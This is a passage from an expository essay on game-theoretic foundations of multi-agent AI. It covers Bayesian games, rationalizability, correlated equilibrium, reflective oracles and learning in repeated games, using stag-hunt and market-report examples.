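John Harsanyi, who had spent two decades studying how rational players should form such beliefs, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He objected that Kadane and Larkey ignored the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Suppose someone betting on what the two market-report agents will do knows their payoffs and is sure that both are rational, yet gives them a 90% chance of cooperating. She violates none of Savage's axioms, but she has ignored that each agent gains by defecting.

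This reply is good for the market-report game but weak for the stag hunt, where either action can be rational, depending on what a player expects others to do. Kadane and Larkey could also say that whether the other players are rational is an empirical question. Harsanyi's more modest answer to that was that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be completely rational.

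Aumann sided with Harsanyi. He thought Kadane and Larkey had overlooked that a rational player must consider how the others reason about her. In his view, this led them to conclude that the theory could not constrain what players expect of each other and must leave the matter to psychology.

### Harsanyi's types

The two hunters know each other's payoffs, but players often don't. The regress then gains further layers, such as what I think you want and what you think I think you want. Harsanyi's three-part paper of 1967–68 gave a compact way to represent all these layers. *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory* (Giocoli, 2008) explains that an ordinary payoff table assumes everyone has the same information when the game begins. Without Harsanyi's method, if two players had known different things for years, the modeller would have to start the game before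 their information diverged.

Harsanyi instead gave each player a *type*, a random variable whose value only that player observes. A *Bayesian game* lists the players, their actions, their possible types, and the payoffs for every combination of types and actions. It also lists the probabilities that a player of each type assigns to the other players' types. All players know this list.

Suppose each hunter is hungry with probability $h$, independently of the other. A hungry hunter values a hare at 5, so he takes the hare whatever he expects the other to do. A hunter who isn't hungry has the payoffs in the table above. If $h$ is 20% and every hunter who isn't hungry goes for the stag, each one's partner joins in 80% of the time. Going for the stag is then worth 3.2 on average, compared with 3 for the hare, so hunters who aren't hungry should go for the stag. If $h$ is 30%, the partner joins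 in at most 70% of the time, so going for the stag is worth at most 2.8 and everyone takes a hare. Two hunters who aren't hungry, and would both prefer to catch the stag together, may therefore take hares because each thinks the other might be hungry.

Two types per player replace an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) use a version in which the type also determines the player's action. A player's type then determines what she believes about the others' actions and payoffs, what she believes about their beliefs, and so on.

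The share of hungry hunters now puts a ceiling on $p$, which gives the hunter a reason for part of her forecast. Below that ceiling, the regress remains. When $h$ is 20%, every hunter taking a hare is also an equilibrium, and the list of types gives no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other.

### Strategies that no belief supports

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out how far rationality alone can narrow a player's choices. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, describe the procedure. First delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Then look at the smaller game that remains, where players can have beliefs only about the surviving strategies, and delete again. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete. Game theorists call the survivors *rationalizable*. (With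 three or more players it matters whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce did not allow this, and later authors did.)

In the market-report game, the first round deletes cooperating because defecting strictly dominates it. In the stag hunt, the procedure deletes nothing, because each option is a best response when the partner chooses it too. Two rational hunters who each believe the other is rational can still choose differently if both forecast wrongly. She goes for the stag because she expects him to do the same, he takes a hare because he expects her to take one, and she ends up with 0.

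Rationalizability stops the regress by letting each player hold her own consistent beliefs about what the others will do and why. A more precise prediction requires an assumption about how one player's beliefs relate to another's.

### Correlated equilibrium and the common prior

Aumann assumes that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that they start with the same probabilities and later differ only because they have different information. This assumption leads to the *correlated equilibrium*, a solution he had introduced in 1974. Suppose two self-driving cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, with payoffs that Aumann uses for the game of chicken.

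| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A signalling device picks one of the three cells other than "both go", each with probability ⅓, and tells each car only its own move. If a car is told to go, the other has been told to yield, so going gives it 7 and yielding would give it 6. If a car is told to yield, the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or go, so yielding gives it an average of 4 and going would give it 3.5. Neither car gains by ignoring its signal, and each gets 5 on average. If the cars randomised independently, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, each would average only 4⅔.

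In general, let $\pi(a,b)$ be the probability that the device suggests $a$ to player 1 and $b$ to player 2. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if, for every action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_b \pi(a,b)\,\bigl[u_1(a,b)-u_1(a',b)\bigr] \ge 0,$$

and the same holds for player 2. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the suggestions are independent. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria easier to compute than Nash equilibria. They don't rescue the market-report agents, because an agent whose signal is "cooperate" still gains 1 by defecting.

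Aumann then proved that players can be in a correlated equilibrium without any device. He describes each state of the world in enough detail to include everything that any player is unsure about, including every player's action. The players share a prior over these states, and in every state each player chooses an action that maximises her expected utility given her own information, which replaces the private signal. Under these assumptions, the prior probabilities of the combinations of actions form a correlated equilibrium. The proof is short. Each player's action is optimal given each piece of information that leads her to choose it, so it is also optimal on average over all of them, as the inequality above requires.

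Including actions in the states breaks with Savage, whose states lie outside the agent's control. Aumann defends this by saying that the model takes the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what anyone will choose. The players remain free to choose. It also changes the meaning of a mixed strategy. In matching pennies nobody has to toss a coin. Each player knows perfectly well what she will show, and the 50% is what the other player thinks about it. (A player in this model may seem to use her own choice as evidence about the others. According to Aumann she uses only the information that led her to it.)

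Another of Aumann's games shows how much depends on the common prior. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee herself at least 1 by choosing top, and the column player can limit the loss to 1 by choosing left. Almost any game theorist would expect them to play this way. Yet every row is a best response to some column and every column is a best response to some row, so rationalizability doesn't rule out any of their choices.

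Suppose both players avoid their safe options. The row player thinks there is a ⅔ chance that they will land on a 9, and the column player thinks there is a ⅔ chance of a −9. Each expects to win ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 9 = 3, which is better than the 2 from the safe option. Both are maximising expected utility, and both expect to profit even though one can win only what the other loses. This could not happen with a common prior, because two expected payoffs calculated from the same probabilities would add up to zero. The only correlated equilibrium is top and left.

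Without a common prior, Aumann's theorem holds only in a weaker form, which gives each player a separate set of probabilities and rules out very little. In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), it allows a solution in which both players give every outcome a positive probability, and another in which each expects nearly the highest payoff in the table.

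### Do rational players share a prior?

Aumann concedes that the common prior is the only part of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. In Savage's theory, each person's preferences yield her own utilities and her own probabilities. Economists have readily accepted that utilities are personal, but Aumann thinks probabilities are different. We can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what our tastes should be, and we criticise people who let their wishes influence their estimates. He sees no rational basis for two people to disagree about probabilities if they have always received exactly the same information.

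Few people have ever been in that position, so the argument relies on an imagined starting point. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim about Bayesian rationality depends on it. The assumption is easier to accept for two AI agents that run the same trained model but have read different documents since training. For agents from different developers, it is about as doubtful as for people.

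Nau and McCardle tried to derive the common prior from a more basic principle, Bruno de Finetti's test of rational belief, which is that nobody should be able to make a sure profit by betting against you. A player who chooses one strategy over another should be willing to accept a side bet that pays the difference in payoff between the two.

The two players who avoided their safe options each accept a bet. The row player bets on the difference between her chosen row and top, so she wins 7 if they land on a 9 and loses 11 if they land on a −9. The column player accepts the corresponding bet against left, winning 7 on a −9 and losing 11 on a 9. Each expects to gain 1, but an observer who takes the other side of both bets collects 11 from one player and pays 7 to the other, making 4 either way.

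Nau and McCardle call an outcome *jointly coherent* if no observer can profit from the players when it occurs without risking a loss in another. They proved that these are exactly the outcomes with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who never let an observer exploit them as a group therefore behave as if they had a common prior.

This explains what is odd about the two optimists, but it doesn't show that either is irrational. Each has accepted a bet she considers favourable, and neither is certain to lose individually, even though they are certain to lose between them. Someone who cares about her own winnings has no obvious reason to care about their combined loss, unless the bets make her wonder why the other player is so confident.

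### What players must know to be in a Nash equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, players can still be unsure what the others expect of them. Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players would have to know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. In the easy case they start from, every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Each is then playing a best response to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. No player needs to know that the others are rational or that they know what she will do.

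Usually players have only forecasts of each other's actions, which Aumann and Brandenburger call *conjectures*. For two players, they proved that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. ("Know" here means "give probability 1 to".)

In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter gives the other a 90% chance of going for the stag. Both are rational, and each knows the other's forecast and that the other is rational. A rational hunter with a forecast of 90% will certainly go for the stag, so each should raise their forecast of the other to 100%. The only pairs of forecasts that the hunters can keep once they know each other's are 0% and 0%, 75% and 75%, and 100% and 100%, which correspond to the game's three equilibria.

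For two players, one level of knowledge is enough for Nash equilibrium. This result surprised many game theorists, who had assumed that equilibrium requires *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. Aumann and Brandenburger had each written the same thing.

With three or more players, guaranteeing that beliefs form a Nash equilibrium takes much more, namely a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures about each other's actions. One example adds a third player, Matt, to matching pennies. Matt can take 2 for certain or bet that the two coins will match, which pays him 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. He agrees with everyone else that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But he thinks there is a ¾ chance that the coins will match, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. In a Nash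 equilibrium the other two players choose independently, so the bet is worth only 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. The players' beliefs therefore don't form a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone is rational and agrees on the odds for each coin.

Knowing another player's forecast is a strong requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer may know the customer statistics a salesman relies on, and so know what he expects her to do, though they caution against putting too much weight on this example. A developer who can inspect an AI agent's forecasts might meet the requirement more often, but the agents in the game are the ones who need to know each other's forecasts.

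Game theory keeps decision theory's rule of maximising expected utility, so Aumann's name for the field, "interactive decision theory", is accurate as far as the rule of choice goes. But game theory also restricts what players may believe about each other. If players are rational, believe each other to be rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on, it follows only that they will choose rationalizable strategies. Predicting a Nash equilibrium also relies on facts about the players that decision theory can't supply, such as whether their beliefs came from a common prior and what they have found out about each other's forecasts.

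Even those facts leave the hunters with three equilibria. Giocoli recalls that Luce and Raiffa concluded in 1957 that Nash equilibrium is not, in general, a guide to action. Following Roger Myerson, he says that players who must choose among several equilibria need some shared "cultural" feature of their surroundings to focus on. Oesterheld told Filan something similar. Pedestrians in the United States can rely on the habit of keeping right, and successful human conventions have had a long time to spread. It is harder to guess what two AI systems will do if they have never trained together and meet such a problem for the first time.

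### Two agents that are almost aligned

Rationalizability is enough for a definite prediction in some games, such as the Traveler's Dilemma. In this game, each agent's payoff is the lower of the two agents' quality levels, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 for a tie. The table gives Conitzer and Oesterheld's calculations of A's payoffs for four of its eight choices.

| A's choice | B: 7 | B: 6 | B: 5 | B: 4 | B: 3 | B: 2 | B: 1 | B: 0 |
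|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If A thinks B might choose 7 or 6, A does better with 6 than with 7. If A is sure that B will choose 5 or less, 7 and 6 give the same payoff, but A could do better than either by matching the highest level it thinks B might choose. So 7 is never a best response, whatever A believes. The same is true for B, so we can delete the top row and the first column. The same reasoning then eliminates 6 in the smaller game, and after seven rounds of deletion only 0 is left.

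The agents need a lot of confidence in each other's reasoning for this, but they don't need a common prior, and neither has to know what the other expects. To rule out 7, A only has to be rational. To rule out 6, it must also believe that B is rational, and to rule out 5, it must believe that B believes A is rational. Getting down to 0 takes six layers of belief, and on a scale from 0 to 1,000 it would take 999.

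The argument can fail if A has even a little doubt that B will choose 0. Suppose A thinks that B will choose 7 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Choosing 6 yields $10p$ and choosing 0 yields $4p + 2(1-p)$, so 6 is better whenever $p$ is above ¼. On the scale from 0 to 1,000, choosing 999 is better than choosing 0 if there is more than about a 0.2% chance that B will choose 1,000. The collapse is therefore less likely between agents that choose by reasoning and aren't quite sure of each other. This is less reassuring for agents that learn by trial and error, because they can reach 0 without any beliefs about rationality.

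Suppose a developer tests whether one of these agents is safe to deploy by pairing it with a partner that always chooses 7. The agent chooses 6, and the quality of the service drops by 1, which the developer could reasonably call a small flaw. The other agent passes the same test with the same result. When the two agents work together, quality falls from 7 to 0. Testing or aligning them one at a time would miss most of this damage, because it comes from each agent's response to the other's flaw.

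Better alignment of each agent can help, but how good it has to be depends on the game. An agent that undercuts a tie by one level gains half the bonus and loses one unit of quality, so it ends up worse off if the bonus is below 2. If the bonus is 1, two agents that choose 7 get 7.5 each, and an agent that dropped to 6 would get only 7. But if the agents could adjust quality in half-steps, undercutting by half a step would leave an agent's payoff unchanged, and with finer steps undercutting would raise it. A developer who doesn't know how finely the agents can adjust their work can't say in advance how small the bonus must be.

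Removing the incentive to undercut also brings back the hunters' problem. With a bonus of 1 and whole steps, all eight ties are equilibria, including the one at 0, so an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. But it needs much less confidence in the other agent than a hunter does in the stag hunt. If A thinks B will choose either 7 or 0, A should choose 7 as long as the probability that B chooses 7 is above 1/14.

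## Treating other agents as ordinary parts of the environment

In every game so far, the modeller chose which parts of the world to count as players. Firm B's agent was a player, the rain and the falling rocks were not, and the modeller applied special ideas, such as equilibrium, only to the players. To firm A's agent, however, B's agent is a program running on a computer, and predicting it is one more problem about how the world works. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that players are physically no more special than rocks or clouds. They ask whether we can derive game theory by starting with a theory of one agent predicting its environment and then putting several such agents into the same environment.

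An agent in such a theory is *embedded*, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about. Many theoretical models of very capable AI place the agent outside the world. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a universally intelligent agent, the agent's only connections to the world are one channel for observations and another for actions. Real agents run on hardware that other agents may be able to study or copy. Savage's tables also separate the agent from the world, because they require that the agent's choice not affect the state. This requirement is easy to meet when the state is whether it rains, but much harder when the state includes a program designed to predict the choice.

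### Two programs play matching pennies

Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and the first wins if the coins match. Each program has unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's source code. Neither has a source of randomness, so each will show either heads or tails with certainty.

If both programs are going to show heads, the second can predict this and should show tails instead. If the first is going to show heads and the second tails, the first should switch to tails. In every case, one program loses, and a correct prediction would have led it to choose differently. So the programs can't both predict correctly and act on their predictions.

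Each program might try to predict the other by running its code. The first then simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever shows a coin. Even an imaginary device that could tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop would not solve this problem. A program with the device could predict ordinary programs, but it could not in general predict another program that also used the device. Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore, who argues that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

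The same trouble can arise with only one agent. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between a guaranteed payoff of ½ and a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, takes the ½, and otherwise it is empty. If the agent knows that it will take the ½, then the box contains 1 and it should take the box. If it knows that it will take the box, then the box is empty and it should take the ½. An agent without a source of randomness therefore can't both know what the two options are worth and pick the better one.

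Classical game theory avoids the contradiction in matching pennies by letting players randomise. But it assumes that the agents it designates as players have this ability, without explaining how an ordinary part of the world would acquire it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask it questions of the form "Is the probability that program $M$ returns 1 greater than $p$?" $M$ may toss coins, and it may also consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Writing $O(M,p)=1$ for yes and 0 for no,

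$$P(M=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

Letting the oracle randomise when the probability exactly equals the threshold prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with a probability above ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to randomise. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

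An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the expected utilities of what each action would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program $E$ that models the world with each action in turn and then returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

$E$ returns 1 with a probability above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above ½, because running $E$ itself might lead it back into endless simulation. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If these amounts have utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, $E$ returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare them two at a time, keeping the better one each time.

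$E$ changes the agent's own action and leaves the rest of the world as it is. The agent therefore follows causal decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would cause.

Now put two of these agents into matching pennies, with a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Let $r$ be the probability that the first shows heads and $s$ the probability that the second does. The first agent wins with probability $s$ if it shows heads and $1-s$ if it shows tails, so its program $E$ returns "heads" with probability

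$$\frac{s-(1-s)+1}{2}=s.$$

In effect, the first agent asks the oracle whether $s$ is above ½. The second agent wants the coins to differ, so it asks whether $1-r$ is above ½. If $s$ were above ½, the first agent would always show heads and the second would always show tails, making $s$ equal to 0. If $s$ were below ½, the first would always show tails and the second would always show heads, making $s$ equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $s$ must be exactly ½. Then $r$ must be ½ too, because otherwise the second agent would always show the same side. The agents therefore reach the game's equilibrium using only the randomness in the oracle's answers, without being programmed to use mixed strategies.

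Fallenstein and colleagues proved in general that when several such agents share an environment, they play a Nash equilibrium of the game that the environment defines, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The environment is a single program that contains the agents, and nobody has to tell an agent which parts of it are players. Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that game theory's special treatment of players is not fundamental.

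This doesn't make the market-report agents cooperate. With the payoffs divided by 4 to fit the scale, defecting is better by ¼ whatever the partner does, so $E$ returns "defect" with probability ⅝, and the oracle's answer to each agent is "defect".

The derivation also makes two strong assumptions, that the agents have a reflective oracle, which no ordinary program can compute, and that they all have the same one. In the stag hunt, one oracle always outputs "stag" for both hunters, another always outputs "hare" for both, and a third outputs "stag" for each of them ¾ of the time. All three are consistent. Whoever chose the oracle therefore chose the equilibrium, and the hunters no longer need a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another. In Myerson's account, a shared feature of the players' culture selects the equilibrium instead.

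Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) build on this model in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, but they find it hard to see what could justify a shared oracle. They tentatively suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It suits two agents from competing developers much less well, because they would have to agree on how to break every tie before they met.

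### Learning about someone who is also learning

The oracle gives each agent correct probabilities from the start. Agents without one would have to learn about each other from experience. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which they can. In this model, the players repeat the same game indefinitely and see each other's actions after every round. Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the others', and starts with a prior over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule and maximises its own long-run payoff, giving later rounds less weight.

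Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually predict each other accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as their priors contain a *grain of truth*. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives nonzero probability to the strategies the other players are using.

Suppose the two firms now produce a market report every week. A's agent thinks there is a 99% chance that B's agent tosses a coin each week to decide whether to work carefully, and a 1% chance that it works carefully for as long as A's agent does. Both agents then work carefully for ten weeks. A coin-tosser would do this with a probability of only 1/1,024, so the careful hypothesis now has a weight of 0.01, and the coin hypothesis has a weight of 0.99/1,024, or about 0.001. This raises the probability of the careful hypothesis to about 91%, and the probability of careful work next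 week to about 96%. After 20 careful weeks, the careful hypothesis is above 99.99%. But if A's agent had given it a probability of 0 at the start, it would still be predicting a coin toss after a thousand careful weeks.

A's prior needs to give B's real strategy only a small probability, and one percent is enough, but even this is hard to guarantee because B's agent is learning too. Its real strategy is to start with some prior about A, update it and respond as well as it can. A's prior has to include that strategy, B's prior has to include A's response to A's own prior, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors give some probability to every strategy in the set.

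Kalai and Lehrer gave a small set of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round and defects only if someone else defects first. If A becomes confident that B will start defecting in round 50, A's best plan may be to start in round 49, and that plan is also in the set. Two Bayesian players with priors over this set either cooperate forever or eventually start defecting forever, depending on those priors. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, breaks the example because the best responses are no longer in the set.

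### Why the condition is hard to meet

Matching pennies shows how a sensible prior can fail. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and at first considers every value equally likely. After ten rounds, B has shown heads six times. A therefore estimates a 7/12 chance of heads in the next round and, wanting to match, shows heads for certain. B reasons in the same way from A's record and also picks one side for certain. Neither prior contains a grain of truth, because each covers only players who randomise with fixed odds, and both players instead choose a definite side based on the other's record.

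*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this problem is widespread. In many repeated games, if the players hold beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense and respond to them optimally, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs meet three conditions at once: the players can learn to predict any strategy in the set they consider, their own best responses belong to that set, and the set is diverse. Roughly, a diverse set that contains a strategy also contains simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.

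Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that the players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, rather than every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games. This class includes coordination games, where the players do well by matching each other's choices, but matching pennies remains the harder case.

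In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved a negative result without assuming anything about the players' priors, or even that the players are Bayesian. In their version of matching pennies, the players win snacks instead of money. For example, B buys A an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

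The argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round. If A makes a prediction that leads A to show tails for certain, and B is a good predictor, B will foresee this and show heads. So if both are to predict well, at least one of them must randomise. A rational player randomises only if she values both actions equally. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, she will randomise only if her tastes for the four snacks make the two actions equally good at exactly that probability. After any finite number of rounds, she could have arrived at only finitely many predictions, but her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact match is zero.

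Foster and Young extended this to players who care about the future. Their proof is much longer because such players can follow complicated conditional plans. In games like matching pennies with slightly uncertain payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any learning rule based on the actions the players observe.

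If both players in a game like matching pennies respond to the frequencies they have observed so far, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. Someone monitoring a platform could therefore find the agents' average behaviour quite predictable, even though the agents keep mispredicting each other from round to round.

### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

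Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to find a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. They fix one oracle and take every strategy that a program with access to it can carry out. The set includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, such as tit-for-tat. It also includes the best responses of a Bayesian player who is unsure which of these strategies the others are using. A program with the oracle can play these best responses by averaging over all the strategies and then asking the oracle one more question to pick the better action.

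A Bayesian agent without an oracle usually has to be more powerful than anything it predicts, so two of them can't predict each other. Programs with the same reflective oracle can predict each other without either having to be more powerful.

Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, to guess whether a program ever stops, we can start with "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess will eventually be right, but we can't be sure of it while it is still "no".

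The algorithm for approximating an oracle works through the possible questions in a fixed order. At step $k$, it proposes answers to the first $k$ questions, as probabilities rounded to multiples of $1/2^k$. It then checks these answers by running the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps. If no refinement of the current answers passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each answer can be changed this way only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles. The algorithm doesn't indicate when an answer has settled, so an agent using it could be acting on a guess that will still change.

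The players may not know what game they are in, or that there are other players. Leike and colleagues found that ordinary Bayesian agents can then fail permanently. In their example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round by doing the opposite of the first. It never tries this, because its prior makes it very probable that any departure from its routine will lead to a reward of 0 forever. The first agent has a similar prior, so neither tries the actions that would correct its beliefs.

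Agents avoid this trap if they use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then picks again. The randomness makes it explore enough to correct a bad prior. Leike and colleagues proved that in any game a program can compute, if all the agents do this, the probability that each plays very nearly a best response approaches 1. The agents don't learn what would happen in situations that never come up, so their plans for those may still be poor.

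According to Wyeth and colleagues, this earlier work did not fully state or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which ordinary Bayesian players know that they are repeating a fixed game. For this setting, they prove that players who give every strategy in the oracle set a positive probability, and respond optimally, eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know that the others are Bayesian too. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the strategies. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up randomising almost evenly.

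Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it draws payoffs from a continuous range, in which exact ties have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues consider only payoffs that a program can compute, and their players have beliefs about programs that may run forever without producing an action. The oracle has to assign probabilities to the missing actions, and it can do so in a way that makes the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply either. It assumes that every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, which takes only actions that the randomising one is reasonably likely to take, and some strategies in the oracle set have no such counterpart.

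Computable payoffs are a natural assumption for software agents, which store numbers with finitely many digits. The ties are harder to believe, because they depend on the shared oracle supplying exactly the right probabilities. Even where the agents converge, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. In the weekly market reports, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so is permanent cooperation if the agents care enough about the future and each would stop cooperating once the other defected.

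### Agents with limited computation

An agent on a real computer has no oracle and can't wait for a series of guesses to settle. It also doesn't know every mathematical fact, although expected utility theory assumes it does. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between 0.6 for certain and an option that pays the value, 0 or 1, of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π. Following the standard theory would mean calculating the digit, which is almost certainly impossible in practice. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, it is sensible to take the 0.6.

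Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask how an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward in each round, rather than a description of the world. They call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

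The first is that, in the long run, the agent's estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives. The second is that the agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate only if it has tested that hypothesis and found its promises too high. To test a hypothesis, the agent follows its recommendation. If $M$ is the set of rounds in which it does so, $r_t$ the reward in round $t$ and $h_t$ the promise, then the hypothesis's record is

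$$\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t),$$

and this must fall without limit if the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis forever.

The box that is empty whenever the agent takes it no longer causes a contradiction, and the agent never has to work out what it would have received from the box. One hypothesis always recommends the certain ½ and promises ½. Because the promise is always accurate, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so from some point on the agent's own estimate must be at least ½. Its estimates can't be too high on average, so it must receive at least ½ on average, which it can do only by taking the certain ½ in nearly every round.

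To show that such agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues built one around an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control of the agent, and the highest bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns. For example, a hypothesis that owns 2, bids 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.8 left, too little to bid 0.9 again. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's share adds up without limit over time, so it can always return eventually for another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. This isn't a problem here, because A's hypotheses only make recommendations to A and don't need to predict B. It would be a problem for two Bayesian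 agents trying to predict each other.

This theory doesn't mention other agents, so it treats B's agent as a part of the environment whose choices affect A's rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues studied two of these agents playing the same game repeatedly, each trying to maximise only its reward in the current round. They proved that in the long run each gets at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single action whatever the other does. In the market-report game this is 1, because defecting gives at least 1 and cooperating may give 0. They also proved that for any pattern of play that gives both agents more than their maximin payoffs on average, some pair of such agents will settle arbitrarily close to that pattern.

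Mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, is therefore possible. This is surprising for agents that care only about the current round. Other standard learning methods, such as responding to how often the other player has taken each action, always end in defection. But unequal patterns are also possible. If both agents cooperate in half of the rounds, and A defects while B cooperates in the other half, A averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5.

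For cooperation to last, hypotheses that recommend defecting must do badly when A tests them. Suppose that B defects in a fraction $f$ of A's tests. A then gets an average of $4-3f$ in those rounds. A hypothesis that promises slightly more than 3 will fail only if this average is no higher than its promise, so B must defect in at least about ⅓ of the tests, even though it cooperates in almost all other rounds. A only records what it earned and doesn't consider whether its own defection caused B's.

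The theorem shows that some pairs of agents will cooperate in this way, but not that two agents built separately will. If A's tests are unrelated to B's, B will be cooperating during nearly all of them. Defecting will then yield a payoff close to 4, as the hypotheses that recommend it predicted. A will therefore have to start following those hypotheses.

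## Changing the game so that cooperation pays

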